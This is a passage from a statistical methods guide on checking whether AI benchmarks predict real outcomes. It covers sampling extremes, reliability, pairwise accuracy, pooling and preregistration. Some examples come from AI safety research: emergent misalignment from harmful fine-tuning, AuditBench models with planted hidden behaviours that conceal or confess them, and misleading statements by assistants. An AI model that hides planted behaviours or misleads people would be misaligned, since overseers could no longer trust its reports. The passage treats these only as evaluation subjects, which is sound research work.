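Fine-tuning a dozen copies of an open model is often easier than finding a dozen comparable released models, and researchers can control how much the copies differ. Wen and colleagues varied their copies by reversing different shares of the preference data.

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) built a much larger panel to study capability. They trained models on 25 collections of text at 14 sizes, using three random seeds, to test whether results from small models predict which collection will produce the best large model. About 80% of pairs of collections ranked in the same order at 150 million parameters as at a billion. At any one size the models differed only in their data and seed, so a developer's reputation or methods could not explain the result. Repeating the largest runs also measured the noise in the outcomes, which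 had a standard deviation between seeds of up to two percentage points on most tasks.

Alignment researchers can vary the amount of harmful training. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it misbehave much more widely, an effect called emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) varied the training schedule and obtained a range of misalignment scores. On one set of questions, the scores correlated at up to 0.86 with how well the model had fitted the harmful data. Scores in a panel like this vary widely, but nearly all of the variation comes from one cause. Any two tests that are sensitive to this kind of training will therefore correlate strongly across the panel, even if they rank ordinary models differently.

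Deliberate faults can also be too obvious. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) checked its multiple-choice misalignment test by instructing GPT-5.2 to answer either as a helpful, honest assistant or as a misaligned AI. The misalignment score was below 1% for the assistant and 99% for the misaligned AI. The test can therefore detect blatant misalignment, but two such extreme policies do not show whether it can rank models in between. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with planted hidden behaviours, notes that models that readily confess to their behaviours are a poor substitute for models that conceal them.

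A planted fault may not appear at all. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models using criteria fixed in advance, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unaltered model.

A team can reduce these problems by varying capability and the fault separately, for instance by training three sizes of model on each of four data mixtures. Capability then cannot produce the whole correlation, though the results still apply most directly to that family of models. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) recommends a mix of baseline and leading systems, plus a few synthetic variations of a kind seen in practice. A study that mixes ordinary and altered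 policies should also report the correlation among the ordinary ones alone, since the gap between the two groups can produce a high correlation by itself.

### Sampling the extremes

Because outcomes cost more to measure than benchmark scores, a team can score 60 policies on the benchmark and measure outcomes only for some of the highest and lowest scorers. *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach* (Preacher, Rucker and colleagues, 2005) traces this design to Alfred Binet, who in 1900 compared the five most intelligent and six least intelligent children in a class of 32.

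If scores follow a normal distribution and the team samples from the top and bottom shares p, the spread ratio is

u = √(1 + zh/p)

where z is the cutoff in standard units and h is the height of the normal curve there. For the outer quarters, z is 0.67 and h is 0.32, so u is 1.36. The table shows what twelve policies can do when the correlation in the target population is 0.5.

| Choice of twelve policies | Spread ratio | Expected correlation in the panel | Power |
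|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1 | 0.50 | 40% |
| Six from each outer quarter | 1.36 | 0.62 | 68% |
| Six from each outer tenth | 1.80 | 0.72 | 90% |

The higher correlation is correct for the panel but too high for the target population. *Extreme Groups Designs* (Preacher, 2015) points out that the slope is not inflated. A team should therefore report the slope and the scatter around the line. Suppose the outcome rises by 0.3 points per benchmark point, and individual outcomes vary around the line with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. If benchmark scores in the target population have a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation there is 0.3 × 10/√(3² + 5.2²) = 0.50. In a panel drawn from the top and bottom quarters of benchmark scores, with a standard deviation of 13.6 points, the same line gives a correlation of 0.62. The Case II correction, with U = 1/1.36, converts 0.62 back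 to 0.50.

Converting the confidence limits in the same way gives an interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.81. A correlation of 0.50 in a random sample of twelve policies would have an interval from −0.10 to 0.83. Sampling the extremes therefore helps much more with showing that a relationship exists than with measuring its strength. Preacher considers the design best suited to pilot studies.

The main risk of studying only policies with high or low scores is missing what happens in between. Outcomes might improve only up to a certain score, or only beyond it, and the two groups would fit a straight line either way. Preacher and colleagues advise analysts to use the actual scores, because labelling policies only "high" and "low" wastes information. They also warn against dropping the middle policies after measuring their outcomes, because this saves no money and lowers power.

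### Measuring the outcome better

More test items or human votes make each policy's outcome more reliable, which brings the expected correlation closer to its error-free value. If k times as many items are available, a reliability of rel becomes

k · rel / [1 + (k − 1) · rel]

The table assumes twelve policies, an error-free correlation of 0.7 and a benchmark with no noise.

| Reliability of the outcome | Expected correlation | Power |
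|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 37% |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 67% |
| 0.97 | 0.69 | 72% |

Quadrupling the outcome items raises a reliability of 0.5 to 0.8, which increases power as much as adding eight policies. If reliability is already 0.9, quadrupling the items raises it to 0.97, which increases power no more than adding one policy. Once reliability is about 0.9, extra money is therefore usually better spent on policies. A team can estimate reliability by splitting the outcome items in half and correlating the two sets of results, as Wang and Han did for their benchmarks.

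Collecting more human ratings can add little to a study. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) examined 1,324 pairs of translation systems with at least 1,300 human ratings per system. BERTScore, an automatic metric, disagreed with the human ranking on 10.2% of pairs. Wei and Jia estimated that the metric's own bias accounted for 8.6 percentage points of this, the choice of test sentences for 1.3 and noise in the human ratings for 0.3. The human ranking itself was wrong for about 5% of pairs, but mostly where the systems were so close that the metric was also near chance. On those pairs, a wrong human ranking hides a metric error about as often as it creates an apparent one, so it has little effect on the overall disagreement rate.

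BERTScore ranked pairs of systems about as accurately as 600 human judgments per system did, so an outcome based on fewer judgments can be less accurate than the metric it is supposed to test. For very similar systems, even a large number of judgments may be too few. Wei and Jia calculated that detecting a one-point difference on a 100-point scale takes at least 10,000 judgments, even from annotators who rate every sentence without error. The top five Chinese–English systems in 2019 were within three points of one another.

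Benchmark noise is often easier to remove. Deutsch and colleagues scored summarisation systems on the whole test set instead of only the inputs that people had rated, which cut the variance of the automatic scores by about 99%. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) found that rating more summaries narrowed the initially wide intervals around metrics' Kendall correlations. Neither method makes up for having few systems.

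### Reporting how often the benchmark picks the better policy

Wei and Jia recommend reporting the share of pairs of policies that a metric ranks correctly, along with the highest share it could reach given the noise in the human ratings. Without ties, the share ranked correctly contains the same information as Kendall's correlation. It is more useful when a study breaks it down by the gap between the two policies.

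Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, did this for small subsets of benchmarks. With ten questions from MMLU-Pro, no method of choosing the questions ranked models two points apart correctly more than 65% of the time. They summarise each subset by the smallest gap at which it is right at least 80% of the time. They sort pairs by the gap on the full benchmark, which plays the role of the outcome. Someone choosing between two policies knows only their benchmark scores, so a validation study should sort by the benchmark gap instead. For the eight invented policies, the result is:

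| Gap in benchmark score | Pairs | Higher scorer has the better outcome | Largest loss from a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points or less | 9 | 5 (56%) | 7 points |
| 6 to 10 points | 8 | 5 (63%) | 3 points |
| 11 points or more | 11 | 10 (91%) | 5 points |

If a measure can predict which of two models will do better, its predictions should be more accurate when the gap between the models' outcomes is larger. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025) tested ways to predict which of two models would do better after fine-tuning. The better predictors became more accurate as the gap grew, but a standard measure of how well a model predicts text became less accurate, which is a strong sign that it was measuring the wrong thing.

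The last column matters because pairwise accuracy counts a mistake that loses one point the same as one that loses seven. Viola (2026) studies this loss, called regret, in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*. Regret is the gap between the best available outcome and the outcome of the policy chosen. Viola proves that the largest loss in any wrongly ranked pair is also the most anyone could lose by picking the top scorer from any subset of the policies. For the invented benchmark, this maximum is seven points.

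Pairs that share a policy are not independent, as with Wen and colleagues' 90 pairs of reward models. Treating the 28 pairs in the example as independent would lower the p-value for 20 correct rankings from 0.18 to 0.04 and narrow the interval for the success rate from 41% to 90% down to 53% to 85%. The same applies to the 300 pairs in *DataDecide*, which compare 25 collections. Its 80% success rate has an interval of about 69% to 88% if the collections are independent. In practice the interval is wider, because many of the collections are variants of the same few sources.

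### Pooling studies

A correlation computed from ten policies has a standard error of 1/√7 = 0.38 on Fisher's transformed scale. Averaging ten independent studies of that size lowers it to 0.38/√10 = 0.12, the same as for one study of 73 policies. A pooled correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% interval from 0.31 to 0.65, compared with −0.19 to 0.86 for a single study of ten policies.

Panels of well-known models overlap, so studies that use them share much of their sampling error. If the errors in ten studies correlate at 0.5, the standard error of the average is 0.28, about the same as for a single study of 16 policies. Teams that plan to pool their results should divide the available models between them.

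Correlations from different studies must also be comparable before they are pooled. One team may have sampled the extremes and another only leading models, so their correlations would differ even if the benchmark worked equally well for both. Preacher and colleagues warn against using extreme-group correlations in a meta-analysis. Teams can instead pool slopes if they used the same scales, or first adjust each correlation to estimate its value in the same target population.

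A hierarchical Bayesian model allows the true correlation to vary between studies. It estimates the average and the amount of variation, then moves each study's result towards the average. Suppose the average is 0.5 and the true values vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the transformed scale. If a study of ten policies found a correlation of 0.80, the model would adjust it to 0.64, because most of its distance from the average is probably due to chance.

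With few studies, such a model depends heavily on its prior, the distribution that the analysts assume before seeing the data. On the transformed scale, a normal prior with standard deviation s carries as much information as 1/s² extra policies, so a standard deviation of 0.5 is equivalent to adding four policies. Suppose twelve policies show a correlation of 0.60, with an ordinary interval from 0.04 to 0.87. Adding this prior centred on zero lowers the estimate to 0.45, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.77. Centring it on a correlation of 0.5 instead gives an estimate of 0.57, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.83. Here the choice of prior determines whether the interval includes zero, so a team should justify its prior with earlier studies and show the result under at least one other.

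### Fixing the criteria in advance

Setting criteria before seeing the results prevents a team from trying several metrics and reporting the best, though it adds no data. For example, *RehearsalBench* compares twelve models' forecasts for simulated banks with their forecasts of 33 real organisational changes. The researchers set five thresholds on 29 October 2026, the day before they began running the benchmark.

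| Criterion | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | At least 0.6 | 0.92 |
| Lower limit of the 95% interval | Above 0 | 0.50 |
| Lowest correlation without one source of changes | At least 0.4 | 0.73 |
| Lowest correlation without one model | At least 0.4 | 0.90 |
| p-value for differences between models on real changes | Below 0.2 | 0.07 |
| Correlation without changes whose source a model recognised (added later) | At least 0.4 | 0.83 |

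The main threshold of 0.6 is a reasonable test of whether any relationship exists, since unrelated rankings of twelve models reach it only about 2% of the time. The 0.2 threshold for differences between models is lenient, because equally good forecasters would pass it one time in five.

Some decisions came later. Models identified the source of nearly every change, and an early screen left only ten of the 38 changes. The researchers then disguised the others more thoroughly and readmitted 23. They settled the final set and added the last check on 2 November, after they had the benchmark results. They disclose this, and they had finalized the new disguises before seeing any scores on real changes. The last check still deserves less weight than the other five.

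The lower limit of 0.50 comes from resampling the real changes while keeping the models fixed. Fisher's formula, which accounts for variation across models but not across changes, gives 0.67 to 0.98. Neither interval reflects both sources of uncertainty. The benchmark also ranked 89% of pairs of models correctly, while ranking them by price got 67% right. More validation studies could include this simple baseline.

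Researchers can also state in advance which result would change their minds. Patel and colleagues propose a pilot study of how well agent rankings carry over to held-out scenarios. If the correlation exceeds 0.95 for all three agent designs, they will weaken their claim that rankings are unstable. They calculate that 80 paired ranks are enough to reliably distinguish a correlation of 0.95 from 0.85. With 12 pairs, the power would be only about 40%, so a small study needs decision rules based on intervals instead of point estimates.

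### A plan for twelve policies

Suppose a team wants to know whether the honesty benchmark from the eight-policy example predicts misleading statements in long working sessions. The team can have reviewers check 1,000 sessions for each of twelve policies.

1. **Define the target population.** The team lists 60 models released in the past year and scores them all on the benchmark. The scores have a standard deviation of 10 points.
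2. **Choose the panel.** It draws five models at random from the top quarter, five from the bottom quarter and two from near the median, with no more than one per developer. The two middle models lower the power to detect a correlation of 0.5 from 68% to 61%, but they can reveal a badly curved relationship. The minimum detectable correlation in the target population is about 0.59, compared with about 0.7 for a random panel.
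3. **Publish the rules.** The main test is whether the slope differs from zero. The team also decides that the benchmark is useful if the interval for the correlation in the target population lies above 0.5, and not useful if it lies below 0.5. Otherwise the question stays open.
4. **Measure the outcomes.** Reviewers do not know which policy they are judging. The team splits the sessions in half to estimate reliability.

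The main results might look like this:

| Result | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in outcome per benchmark point | 0.35 points | 0.14 to 0.56 |
| Scatter around the line | 3.8 points | |
| Correlation in the panel | 0.77 | 0.34 to 0.93 |
| Correlation in the target population | 0.68 | 0.27 to 0.89 |
| Chance that the higher scorer of two random models is better | 74% | 59% to 85% |

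The team should also report reliability, pairwise accuracy by the gap in benchmark score, the correlation with each model left out in turn, and the partial correlation after adjusting for capability. It should label any unplanned analysis as exploratory. Viola recommends publishing every policy's scores and outcomes and the number of trials behind each outcome, which here would fit in a twelve-row table, so that readers can judge how useful the benchmark is for their own decision.

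Twelve policies are too few for a firm guarantee about a thirteenth. Viola considers 95% bounds on regret that assume only that a new policy is drawn in the same way as the others. With twelve policies, such a bound fails to exclude any loss, however large, at least 35% of the time, and avoiding this completely takes at least 19 policies. Any prediction this study makes about a new model therefore relies on further assumptions, such as a linear relationship with constant scatter.

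The invented results show that higher scores go with better outcomes, but the interval includes 0.5, so by the team's own rule they don't settle whether the benchmark is useful. A second panel of twelve new models with the same result would narrow the interval only to 0.41 to 0.85. Raising the lower limit above 0.5 would take five such panels.
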